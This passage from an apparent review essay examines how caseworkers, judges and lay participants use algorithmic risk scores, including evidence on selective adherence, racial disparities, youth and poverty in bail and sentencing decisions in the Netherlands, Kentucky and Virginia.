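Extreme scores got more attention, and workers who disagreed with one usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They said it relied too heavily on a family's past, gave too much weight to particular factors such as a parent's drinking, and lacked context. In one case that scored 19, the team decided not to investigate because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. In another, a child had been injured in a fight with her mother, and a worker guessed that the family would have scored 1 without its long record, because the tool didn't account for the injury.

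Many of these criticisms were correct. The workers had learned in training that the score was not based on the new report, so it couldn't reflect a fresh injury. Other criticisms were guesses, as when one worker attributed a score to a parent's drink-driving charge, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The tool also did not use the new report when its score agreed with the team's judgment, but workers mentioned this only when the score disagreed.

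High scores changed the decision in just two cases. A score of 16 led one team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child, and a 20 led another to alert colleagues who were already investigating the family. Across the cases, scores and decisions had no detectable relationship, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Even the absence of a relationship would not prove that workers ignored the scores, since they may have noticed the extreme ones and then discounted them. It would suggest that the workers' own judgments had little in common with the tool's predictions. That is plausible, because workers were judging a new allegation while the tool was predicting a later removal from home.

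Scores have had more effect elsewhere. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. These supervisors received the score with the case records, whereas the Douglas County teams were meant to form a view before seeing it. The order may explain some of the difference in effect, but the tools, staff and decisions also differed.

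### When agreement is a good reason to trust a tool

An official who trusts a score more because it agrees with her is not necessarily biased. If she has good grounds for her view, agreement is evidence that the tool works.

Suppose a tool is equally likely to be 90 percent accurate or no better than a coin flip, and a reader is 80 percent sure that a case is high risk. If the tool is good, it will call the case high risk with probability

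0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The first term covers cases where she and the tool are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. A coin flip would agree with her half the time, so after agreement the chance that the tool is good is 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60 percent. The probability that a good tool would disagree with her is 0.26, so after disagreement the chance that the tool is good is 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34 percent.

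This reader started with no opinion about the tool, used Bayes' rule correctly and ended up trusting it much more when it agreed with her. The same reasoning could explain the higher trust ratings from the Dutch officers and the mental health professionals, as well as the extra scepticism of the self-described experts. A reader who is 95 percent sure of her view should lower her estimate of the chance that the tool is good to 22 percent when it disagrees with her. This is justified only if she is right that often, but Bashkirova and Krpan compared people by the expertise they claimed, which doesn't show how often they were right.

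The argument also requires the reader and the tool to make their mistakes independently. Suppose the poor tool simply repeats what most officials think, and this reader thinks the same. The poor tool will always agree with her, while the good one will do so only 74 percent of the time. Agreement should then lower the chance that the tool is good from 50 to about 43 percent. A tool that has learned from officials' past decisions could share their errors in this way, and officials would then be wrong to treat its agreement as independent support.

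In *When two wrongs don't make a right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts sometimes saw AI advice that mirrored their own flawed estimates, and this advice reinforced their errors. Time pressure seemed to weaken the effect, although one might expect hurried people to accept agreement more readily.

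### Separating inference from motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Motivated reasoning and Bayes' rule both predict that people will trust a tool that agrees with them, so to tell the two apart, researchers need situations in which their predictions differ.

One such prediction is about how much the score should change a reader's belief about the case. The reader in the example thinks the tool has an even chance of being good, so she expects it to be right 70 percent of the time. Agreement should raise her belief that the case is high risk from 80 to 90 percent, and disagreement should lower it to 63 percent. The fall is larger because she expected agreement, so disagreement tells her more. A motivated reader would instead raise her belief a lot after agreement and lower it only a little after disagreement. To test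 this, researchers would have to ask for the probability of the same outcome before and after the score. The self-diagnosis experiment could not test it because it asked only about whichever diagnosis the participant currently preferred.

Trust should also carry over from case to case. If the tool agrees with the reader once and disagrees once, and she is 80 percent sure both times, her estimate of the chance that the tool is good should end up at about 43 percent, whichever came first. Someone whose trust recovers fully as soon as the tool agrees again is not learning about its accuracy. Researchers could also tell people convincingly how accurate the tool is. Agreement in one case would then be no reason to trust the tool more, so any rise in trust would need another explanation.

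The caseworkers' one-sided criticism may reflect motivated reasoning, or it may arise because teams that already agree with the score have little reason to spend time on the tool's flaws. To test this, researchers could point out the same flaw, such as the missing allegation, to teams that agree with the score and teams that don't, then ask both how much weight the score deserves. If only the teams that disagreed gave the score less weight because of the flaw, saving time would no longer explain the difference.

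The nearest evidence comes from advice between people. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Andreas Kappes and colleagues in which participants bet money on their judgments and could change the bet after seeing a partner's opinion. Participants took the strength of the partner's opinion into account when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. Someone judging only the partner's reliability should have used it in both cases.

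## Group stereotypes and unequal readings of the same score

An official's first judgment of a case may come partly from her beliefs about the person's group. If she thinks young black men are dangerous, she may accept a high score for a young black man because it fits that belief and find fault with a low one because it doesn't. This selective adherence can produce unequal decisions even when the score is equally accurate for every group.

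Green and Chen use the term "disparate interactions" for differences between groups that arise from how people respond to a score, whether or not the score itself is biased. Selective adherence is one possible cause. Double counting is another, because people who count a criminal record twice will overestimate the risk of whichever group tends to have longer records, even if they never think about the group. Differences between judges can also create a gap. If the judges who ignore low scores happen to work where many black defendants live, black defendants will benefit less from low scores, even though no single judge treats them differently from white defendants.

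### Scores for black and white defendants

Green and Chen took their 500 defendants, 303 black and 197 white, from US Justice Department records of felony cases in large counties between 1990 and 2009. Participants read each defendant's race, gender, age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and missed court dates. The tool used the same facts except race and gender. Both the tool's predictions and the participants' answers were in steps of 10 percentage points.

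They earned $2 for taking part and up to 8 cents for each prediction:

payment = 8 cents × (1 − (prediction − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or had a new arrest, and 0 otherwise. A participant who predicted 30 percent earned about 7 cents if the defendant did neither and 4 cents otherwise. Under this formula, people earn the most on average by reporting their true estimate, so anyone who deliberately exaggerated the risk of black defendants could expect to earn less.

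The 304 participants who saw scores gave estimates that were, on average, about three fifths of the way from the unaided group's estimate to the score (an influence of 0.61). When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, it had almost the same influence for black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, it had more influence for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). If race made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about 2% of experiments.

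The gap is small in percentage points. Scores that were higher than the unaided estimates raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. Since participants answered in steps of 10, the difference of 1.2 points is what would result if one participant in eight went up an extra step for black defendants. This slight difference produces a large difference in influence because these scores were only 11 points higher than the unaided estimates on average. Measured in percentage points, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Green and Chen got a much smaller p-value (0.003) when they analysed individual predictions instead of averages for each defendant, but that test treated the predictions as independent even though each participant had made 25 of them.

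The results for lower scores are also hard to reconcile with selective adherence. A participant who believed that black defendants were dangerous should have resisted low scores for them and readily accepted low scores for white defendants. Green and Chen had predicted both effects, but lower scores reduced the average estimate by 14 points for both groups. The lower scores averaged 25 points below the unaided estimates, which makes the influence measure more reliable for them than for the higher scores.

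### Race or criminal record

Green and Chen also compared participants' predictions with the score. The predictions were higher than the score in 30.0 percent of cases involving black defendants and 22.0 percent of those involving white defendants. They were lower in 29.2 and 37.2 percent, respectively, and matched the score equally often for both groups. This comparison suits people who start from the score and adjust it, as about half of the 156 participants who described their method said they did. Another 37 percent said they formed their own view first.

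When Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' other characteristics, race no longer predicted these departures. Participants were more likely to go above the score when defendants were young, faced a violent charge, had more arrests and convictions, or had missed court before. The tool had already counted all of these facts, so Green and Chen attribute much of the racial gap to double counting, because the black defendants had longer records. They averaged 4.2 prior arrests, compared with 2.4 for the white defendants, and a third had missed an earlier court date, compared with 19 percent.

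An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose participants go above the score for 50 percent of defendants with a long record and 10 percent of the rest, whatever their race. If 40 percent of black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants have a long record, participants will go above the score for 26 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. That is the same 8-point gap as in the experiment, and none of it comes from a belief about race.

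Black and white defendants with the same score missed court or had a new arrest at about the same rates, so participants could not justify going above the score for black defendants on the grounds that the tool underestimated their risk. None of the participants who described their reasoning in the exit survey mentioned adjusting for racial bias in arrests.

However, the distance between people's predictions and a score is a poor measure of how they use it, because it includes disagreement that existed before they saw the score. Suppose that, without the score, participants would rate a black defendant's risk 10 points above it and a white defendant's risk exactly at it. If they then move three fifths of the way to the score in both cases, they will still be 4 points above it for the black defendant. They have used the score in the same way for both defendants, and it has reduced the gap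 from 10 points to 4. The influence measure avoids this problem.

When the score was higher than a participant's unaided estimate, the defendant's race predicted how much the score influenced the participant, even after Green and Chen controlled for prior convictions and the type of charge. This is their best evidence that participants responded to race itself, but the difference was about one percentage point. Fogliato and colleagues found no such difference, though they could have missed a modest one. Double counting has more support from other research, since Agarwal and colleagues also found it among radiologists, in a task where race played no part.

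The scores improved the accuracy of participants' predictions about both groups by similar amounts, in each case closing nearly 60 percent of the gap between unaided participants and the tool. Green and Chen suspect that racial differences would be larger in court, where a judge may see the defendant's face and name instead of one word in a description. But judges may give the score less weight than online participants do, which would leave less room for unequal influence.

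### Dutch teachers with low scores

An experiment can test for stereotyping more directly by changing only a person's name. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board, as ordinary citizens in the Netherlands can. They chose which of three teachers to let go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. All participants read that the score was 95 percent accurate, but half read that an algorithm had produced it and half that consultants had.

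The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with a 4 always had a good or mixed written evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a bad one. Participants therefore had to decide whether to follow the scores or the written evaluations.

Most people followed the written evidence, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. In the first study, in February 2020 with 605 participants, 11.5 percent let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9 percent did when it came from consultants. In the second study, a month later with 904 participants, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so participants showed no special deference to the algorithm. But each participant made only one decision, with the contrary evidence right next to the score, and had no chance to come to rely on the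 tool.

The second study also tested selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname. For the rest, she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, whom others in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc restricted this analysis to the 792 participants of Dutch descent. Of those who saw the name El Amrani, 12.3 percent (about 47 of 383) let the teacher go, compared with 8.6 percent (about 35 of 409) of those who saw the Dutch name.

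With numbers this small, the difference could well be due to chance. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and 0.083 in the usual two-sided test. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance, which justifies the one-sided test, but the result is only just below the conventional limit of 0.05. When they left out people who hadn't read the task properly, the shares fell to 9.5 and 7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. An experiment would need about 2,100 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the original one.

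Nearly all of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They let El Amrani go in 12.9 percent of cases and the teacher with the Dutch name in 6.2 percent. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. Because the interaction between the teacher's name and the source of the score was not significant (p = 0.147), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow both kinds of advice selectively. But the sample was small for detecting an interaction, so this is weak evidence that the two gaps were equal. Taken alone, the algorithm group showed hardly any sign of selective adherence.

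The results do count against another of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's predictions, that algorithms would make selective adherence worse. They had reasoned that people might feel freer to act on their prejudices if they had a seemingly neutral number, but the gap was smaller with the algorithm.

Even if the gap were certain, it would not show that participants used the score selectively. The researchers changed only the name of the teacher with the lowest score, so participants who discriminated against El Amrani regardless of her score would have produced the same result. The researchers would have needed a version without scores to see whether participants let El Amrani go more often based on the written evaluations alone.

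### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc planned to repeat the experiment with Dutch civil servants, but a scandal broke while they were preparing it. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to flag risky claims for childcare benefits, and nationality was one of its inputs. Officials checked the flagged claims by hand. They wrongly accused families of fraud, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin, and in some cases demanded tens of thousands of euros back. Parliament published a report on the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

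Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of selective adherence, since the algorithm's flags matched a common stereotype and officials often failed to override them. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. But officials who accepted every flag would also have harmed minorities most, because the algorithm flagged minorities more often. The scandal therefore doesn't show that officials treated the same flag differently for different families.

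In February 2021, 1,345 civil servants took part in a further study. This time participants followed the algorithm's low score less often than the consultants' (4.8 percent compared with 8.6). The 1,203 participants of Dutch descent also let El Amrani go less often than the teacher with the Dutch name, by 5.0 to 8.3 percent. The statistical evidence for this reversal is stronger than for the original result, with a two-sided p-value of 0.020.

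| Participants of Dutch descent who let the lowest-scoring teacher go | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal probably made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. The 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms were not detectably less likely to follow a low score from an algorithm than one from consultants. This suggests that the scandal had reduced trust in algorithms. Reduced trust doesn't explain the result for El Amrani, though, because civil servants also favoured him when consultants had produced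 the score.

The participants may have been trying to avoid discrimination, or just to avoid looking prejudiced. They may have worried about looking prejudiced because the invitation came from a survey panel linked to the government, weeks after a discrimination scandal had brought that government down. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility but think a real change in attitude is more likely.

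Apart from the scandal, the two studies differed in their participants and, slightly, in their task. The civil servants were older than the citizens, better educated and more often men. For them, the lowest-scoring teacher always had the most favorable written evaluation, whereas some of the citizens had seen a mixed evaluation of her. Without a group of civil servants from before the scandal, we can't tell how much of the reversal the scandal caused. The result does show that officials who know a stereotype won't necessarily act on it, and may even lean the other way when they think about discrimination.

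### Kentucky judges and lenient recommendations

Kentucky's 2011 law gave judges the same recommendation for black and white defendants with the same risk score. In the March 2024 version of her study, Albright found that before the law, judges released similar shares of low and moderate-risk black and white defendants without money bail. Afterwards, white defendants at these risk levels were 10 percentage points more likely than black defendants to be released this way. Among high-risk defendants, for whom judges received no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap in either period.

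Albright estimated that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. These estimates adjust for the exact score, the charge and the defendant's record. They come from the 2024 draft because the April 2025 version leaves out the racial comparison and focuses on the recommendation's average effect.

The scores themselves also disadvantaged black defendants, who averaged 6.4 points compared with 5.3 for white defendants. Albright calculated what would have happened if judges had released without money bail every defendant at low or moderate risk and none at high risk. Under that rule, 94.8 percent of white defendants and 91.5 percent of black defendants would have avoided money bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. In practice, 46 percent of white defendants and 36.7 percent of black defendants avoided it, a gap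 of 9.3 percentage points, so most of the gap came from judges' overrides.

Judges heard the same kind of details from police reports before the law, when the racial gap was small or absent. If those unrecorded details were worse, on average, for black defendants, and so gave judges good reason for these overrides, the gap should have existed before the law too.

That argument is strong but not conclusive. Before the law took effect, judges released only about 30 percent of low and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. They may have chosen the clearest cases, in which few defendants of either race had anything serious in the police report. The recommendation then led them to consider many cases that were less clear, where the details in the report could have made more difference.

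### One judge or many

The gap could also arise without any judge treating black and white defendants differently. Suppose that Judge Ford and Judge Grant, who work in different counties, each see 100 low and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, both release 30 percent of each group without money bail. Afterwards, Ford follows the recommendation more often and releases half of each group, while Grant changes nothing:

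| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Ford | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| Judge Grant | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 |
| Both judges | 63 of 150 (42%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The law has created an 8-point racial gap across the two counties, although each judge released the same share of both groups.

Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. In more than half of its counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. When Albright's estimates allowed for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendation, the racial gap fell from about 8 percentage points to 2 and was no longer statistically significant. When the black share of a judge's caseload was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's use of release without money bail rose by about 4 points less.

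The reason these judges responded less is harder to establish. Albright found that the pattern wasn't explained by the judges' race, gender or experience, how competitive their elections were, how often the defendants they released had missed court or been arrested, or local crime rates. But when she also accounted for whether a county was rural, the link between a judge's caseload and response was no longer statistically significant, though it remained about as large. Judges in cities may respond less for reasons unrelated to race. Albright favors the explanation that recommendations give judges less political protection in racially mixed places.

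These results make it unlikely that the gap came mainly from judges who followed the recommendation for white defendants and overrode it for similar black ones. Some judges may still have done so, since the remaining 2 points could be real. Stereotypes could also have contributed to the differences between judges. A judge in a mixed county might distrust lenient recommendations because she thinks of local defendants as black and dangerous. She would then override them for white defendants too, so a comparison within her own cases would show no racial gap.

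Albright notes that an earlier study of the same law, by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson in 2018, found no remaining change in racial disparities after accounting for differences in how courts responded. Both studies therefore fit a disparate interaction much better than selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc nevertheless cite Stevenson's study as consistent with selective adherence, because judges overrode low scores more often for black defendants.

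## Judges' views on youth, blame and poverty

A judge can sentence two defendants with the same risk score differently without stereotyping either one or doubting the score. Sentencing judges usually consider both how much a person is to blame for the crime and how likely the person is to commit another. Eight in ten judges in a survey thought both should count, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. Some facts about a defendant raise the predicted risk but lower the blame, so a judge who accepts the prediction may still have a reason to override the recommendation.

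### Youth as a reason for and against leniency

Youth is the clearest example, because young people reoffend more often than older people, but American law often treats them as less responsible for what they do. In 2005 the Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, and in 2012 it barred mandatory life sentences without parole for such crimes.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) compares two invented defendants. James, 18, is charged with marijuana possession. He has another possession charge pending and has missed court once. Carl, 40, is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. Both could receive the same risk score for violent reoffending, James mainly because of his age and Carl because of his record.

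A simple formula shows how a judge might respond. Suppose she rates risk and blame from 0 to 100 and gives risk a weight of *w*:

severity = *w* × risk + (1 − *w*) × blame

The judge accepts the tool's prediction and puts both men's risk at 60. She puts James's blame at 20 and Carl's at 80, then averages risk and blame to get a severity of 40 for James and 70 for Carl. If she jails anyone whose severity is above 50, she jails Carl and not James. The court record will show that she overrode a high score for James, a young man, although she agreed with the score.

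Age can make up a large part of a risk score. Stevenson and Slobogin examined the COMPAS scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial tool with a secret formula. Age alone accounted for 57 percent of the variation in its violent reoffending score, while the current charge and criminal record together accounted for about 20 percent. Some of that 57 percent may reflect inputs the researchers couldn't see, such as employment. Age accounted for 27 percent of the variation in COMPAS's general reoffending score. An 18-year-old gets 21 more points than a 50-year-old on Virginia's 2017 worksheet for fraud and larceny, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15.

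Stevenson and Slobogin worry most about judges who don't know how much of a risk score comes from age. A label such as "high risk of violence" sounds like a judgment of someone's character. If it leads the judge to raise James's blame from 20 to 50, his severity rises to 55 and she jails him. His youth, which should have lowered his blame, has raised it through the label. In a survey, only 29 percent of Virginia judges said they were very familiar with their state's tool, so many may not realise how much age counts. Still, the evidence that judges confuse risk with character comes from the wording of court opinions. None of these studies measured how much blame judges assigned before and after seeing a score.

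Judges also do not always treat youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies of age and sentence length. Older offenders received longer sentences in 40 percent of the studies and shorter ones in 57 percent.

### Young defendants in Virginia

In July 2002 Virginia began using a risk tool statewide for people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny felonies. It applied only to those with no violent convictions whose sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The tool predicted whether they would be convicted of a new felony within three years. It added 13 points for being under 30, compared with nine for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. If the total was low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended diversion, which meant probation or another alternative to jail, or sometimes a short jail term instead of prison. The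 state set the cut-off to select the lowest-risk quarter of offenders.

In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. They also found that judges diverted only 44 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The abstract of their 2024 article gives no figures and doesn't mention race or changes in use over time, but it repeats the main conclusions that judges responded to the tool, that they often departed from it in systematic ways, and that the state saw no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

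Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the tool was adopted and found no overall change in how many went to jail or prison, even though the tool could only recommend leniency. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

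Relative to older defendants, those under 23 saw their chance of incarceration rise by 4 percentage points and their sentences grow by about 12 percent. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with the tool, the relative increases were 15 percentage points for incarceration and 45 or 53 percent for sentence length (the working paper gives both figures). *Young and Dangerous*, a law review article, cites this research for the claim that risk tools lead to longer sentences for young offenders than for older ones for the same conduct. A relative increase doesn't show that, because young defendants may have started with shorter sentences.

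Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges used their discretion to protect young defendants. The difference between 4 and 15 points is weak evidence for this, because judges often ignored the tool for defendants of all ages. If they had followed it in a random 27 percent of cases and otherwise sentenced as before, the 15-point increase would also have shrunk to 4.

Comparing defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence is more informative. Those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted, whether or not the tool recommended it. But younger defendants get more points for their age, so a 40-year-old with the same total as a 20-year-old must have more points for something else, such as a recent arrest. A judge who ignored age and looked only at those other facts would also seem lenient towards the young. Holding the recommended sentence constant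 removes some of this difference, but not all.

Some of the leniency may also have come from prosecutors. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia followed guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agreed on the sentence in advance.

### Reoffending, race and declining use in Virginia

Virginia's tool did not reduce reoffending. In the main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about 1 percentage point, and most other measures showed no clear change. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges' leniency towards young people. A tool that identifies risky people largely by their age can't prevent much crime if judges are reluctant to lock up the young.

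They also considered whether incarceration had made people more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the benefit. This seems unlikely, because defendants just above the cut-off, who were incarcerated more often, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. Another possible reason is that reoffending is hard to predict. Among people who weren't incarcerated, the risk score explained less than 2 percent of the variation in reoffending. Judges may also have already known much of the information it provided.

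Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the gap between black and white defendants, though they couldn't rule out a 12 percent relative increase in black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants', partly because black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black defendants above the cut-off than white defendants with similar scores.

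The tool's influence declined over time. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and was too small to distinguish from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45 to 50 percent of low-risk defendants in the early years, but only 35 to 40 percent by 2017. Judges may have concluded that the scores weren't useful, or the effects of training and novelty may have worn off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see the decline as evidence against the fear that judges will rely too heavily on such tools.

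### Poor and affluent defendants

Poverty can also lead judges towards either a lighter or a harsher sentence. A judge may think a poor man had fewer choices and so deserves leniency, but may also think that someone without steady work is more likely to offend again. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, tested how a risk assessment affects this balance. They asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a fictional man convicted of a drug offence.

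Each judge read one of four versions of the case. In two, the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version of each included risk assessment information, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University quotes the resulting chances of jail or prison:

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change in percentage points |
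|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |

The two changes almost exactly canceled out. The average chance of incarceration was about 53 percent with or without the risk information, so the information would have appeared to make no difference in a study that measured only the average effect.

If about 85 judges read each version, the interaction of 30.5 points is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less certain, because each of the two changes is only about twice its standard error and experiments of this size tend to overestimate the interactions they detect.

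Skeem and colleagues suggest that the risk information shifted judges' attention from blame to risk. The formula for James and Carl shows how this could change which man gets the harsher sentence. Suppose judges rate the poorer man 60 for risk and 40 for blame, and the affluent man 40 for risk and 60 for blame. If they give risk a weight of 0.3, the severity is 46 for the poorer man and 54 for the affluent one. If seeing a score raises the weight to 0.7, the severity becomes 54 for the poorer man and 46 for the affluent one, even though the judges' ratings of both men are the same as before.

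The researchers also suggest that the risk information brought stereotypes to mind, so that judges took the same score to mean a higher risk for the poorer man. In that case, the judges would have changed their estimate of his risk, but not necessarily the weight they gave to risk. The experiment recorded only the judges' sentences, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Both explanations are also guesses made after the fact, since the researchers had tentatively predicted that risk information would affect the two defendants alike.

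In Virginia, by contrast, judges who had risk scores were more likely to divert unemployed defendants than employed ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Unemployment added to the score, so the unemployed defendants must have had fewer points from other sources, which may have made them look more deserving. Still, if scores generally led judges to treat poverty as a reason for severity, one would expect some sign of it in Virginia. Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case with a moderate to high risk, where irrelevant details can most affect the decision, and they acknowledge that the effect may be weaker in court.

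### Whether a score makes risk matter more

To find out whether risk scores change how much weight people give to risk, researchers need to know both how risky people think a defendant is and what they decide. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, collected both from 2,140 lay participants. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, a quarter of the participants estimated risks and the others made decisions. Only some people in each group saw a risk score.

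No participant both estimated risk and made decisions, because being asked about risk might have made people think about it more when they decided. Green and Chen instead used the average estimate from the group that estimated risk as the risk perceived by the group that made decisions. For example, if participants who saw scores estimated a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average, Green and Chen assumed that participants who saw scores and made decisions also perceived a 30 percent risk.

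In the bail setting, a rise of 10 percentage points in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when participants saw no score and by 2.39 when they saw one. At a perceived risk of 30 percent, seeing the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28 to 22 percent. At 60 percent, it raised the chance from about 70 to 79 percent. In Green and Chen's simulations, this shift lowered detention overall but widened the gap in detention rates between black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, because black defendants had higher perceived risks.

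Participants seemed unaware of the change. Those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

The response to risk might also be steeper because scores bring people's risk estimates closer together. Suppose four people each detain anyone whose risk they put above 50 percent. Without a score, they put one defendant's risk at 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent, an average of 30, and one of the four detains him. They put a second defendant's risk at 40, 60, 70 and 70 percent, an average of 60, and three detain him. If a score brings all their estimates to 30 percent for the first defendant and 60 percent for the second, nobody detains the first and everybody detains the second. Detention now rises more steeply with the average estimate, although all four people have kept the same threshold. Green and Chen rule out the possibility that scores merely made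 participants more confident, but that does not rule out greater agreement between participants.

In the loan setting, seeing a score lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Participants who made decisions nevertheless rejected about the same share of applications with a score (23.1 percent) as without one (22.1 percent). Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more risk-averse, which cancelled out the effect of the lower estimates. They calculate that rejections would otherwise have fallen to 14.9 percent.

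This conclusion holds only if the people making decisions took in the scores as fully as the people estimating risk. The estimators had a good reason to use the score because they earned a bonus for accuracy, while the decision-makers received a flat fee. If the decision-makers had paid little attention to the score, they would have kept rejecting the same share of applicants, which would have appeared in the analysis as greater caution. They didn't ignore it completely, because applicants whose estimated risk fell more also tended to have a more favourable change in rejections. But if they partly ignored it, that could explain at least some of the result.

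Green and Chen show that better predictions don't automatically lead to matching decisions. It is less certain whether scores change what people care about, especially for judges, who have usually already thought about the purposes of bail and punishment.

### Overrides as errors or as different aims

A judge who releases people with high scores and jails people with low ones can seem bad at prediction, but this inference ignores the judge's other goals. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

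The inference is safer at bail, where many judges are legally limited to considering risk. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues therefore chose bail for their 2018 comparison of judges with an algorithm. They found that judges tended to release high-risk defendants who faced minor charges, and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. The judges may have misread the charge as a sign of risk. They may also have been reluctant to release someone accused of a terrible crime, whatever the risk, even though bail is not a punishment. Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people also influences bail decisions, and they suspect that earlier studies overestimated how often judges predict badly.

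Researchers studying judges in Virginia tested whether they were overriding the tool because they had better information about risk. The researchers built a second risk prediction from the court records and checked whether it explained the overrides. It didn't, but whether the defendant was young, unemployed or a woman did. This pattern is consistent with judges acting out of mercy, but it could also reflect mistaken beliefs about how often such people reoffend. Judges may also have learned something about risk in the courtroom that the second prediction missed, since it used only recorded facts.

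Some overrides don't fit either explanation well. A judge might agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but think that prison would make him worse. The judge is then predicting the effect of the sentence, which the score doesn't estimate. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that incarceration increased later charges among defendants under 23 near the cut-off, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

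A judge who cites a high score may have been persuaded by it, or may have used it to support a decision she already wanted to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny.

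Asking judges for a risk estimate as well as a sentence would be the most direct way to tell a different aim from a different prediction. But if judges are asked about risk first, they may give it more weight in the sentence, which is why Green and Chen used separate groups. Judges who are asked afterwards have a reason to lower their estimate to fit the sentence they have just chosen.

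## Beliefs about the tool and about who is blamed for mistakes

A judge who overrides a score to spare a young defendant may still accept the prediction. Other judges doubt the tool, misunderstand it or have never noticed its output on the form. Judges also expect criticism if someone they release commits a crime, and the tool's recommendation can change how much they expect.

### What Virginia judges think of their tool

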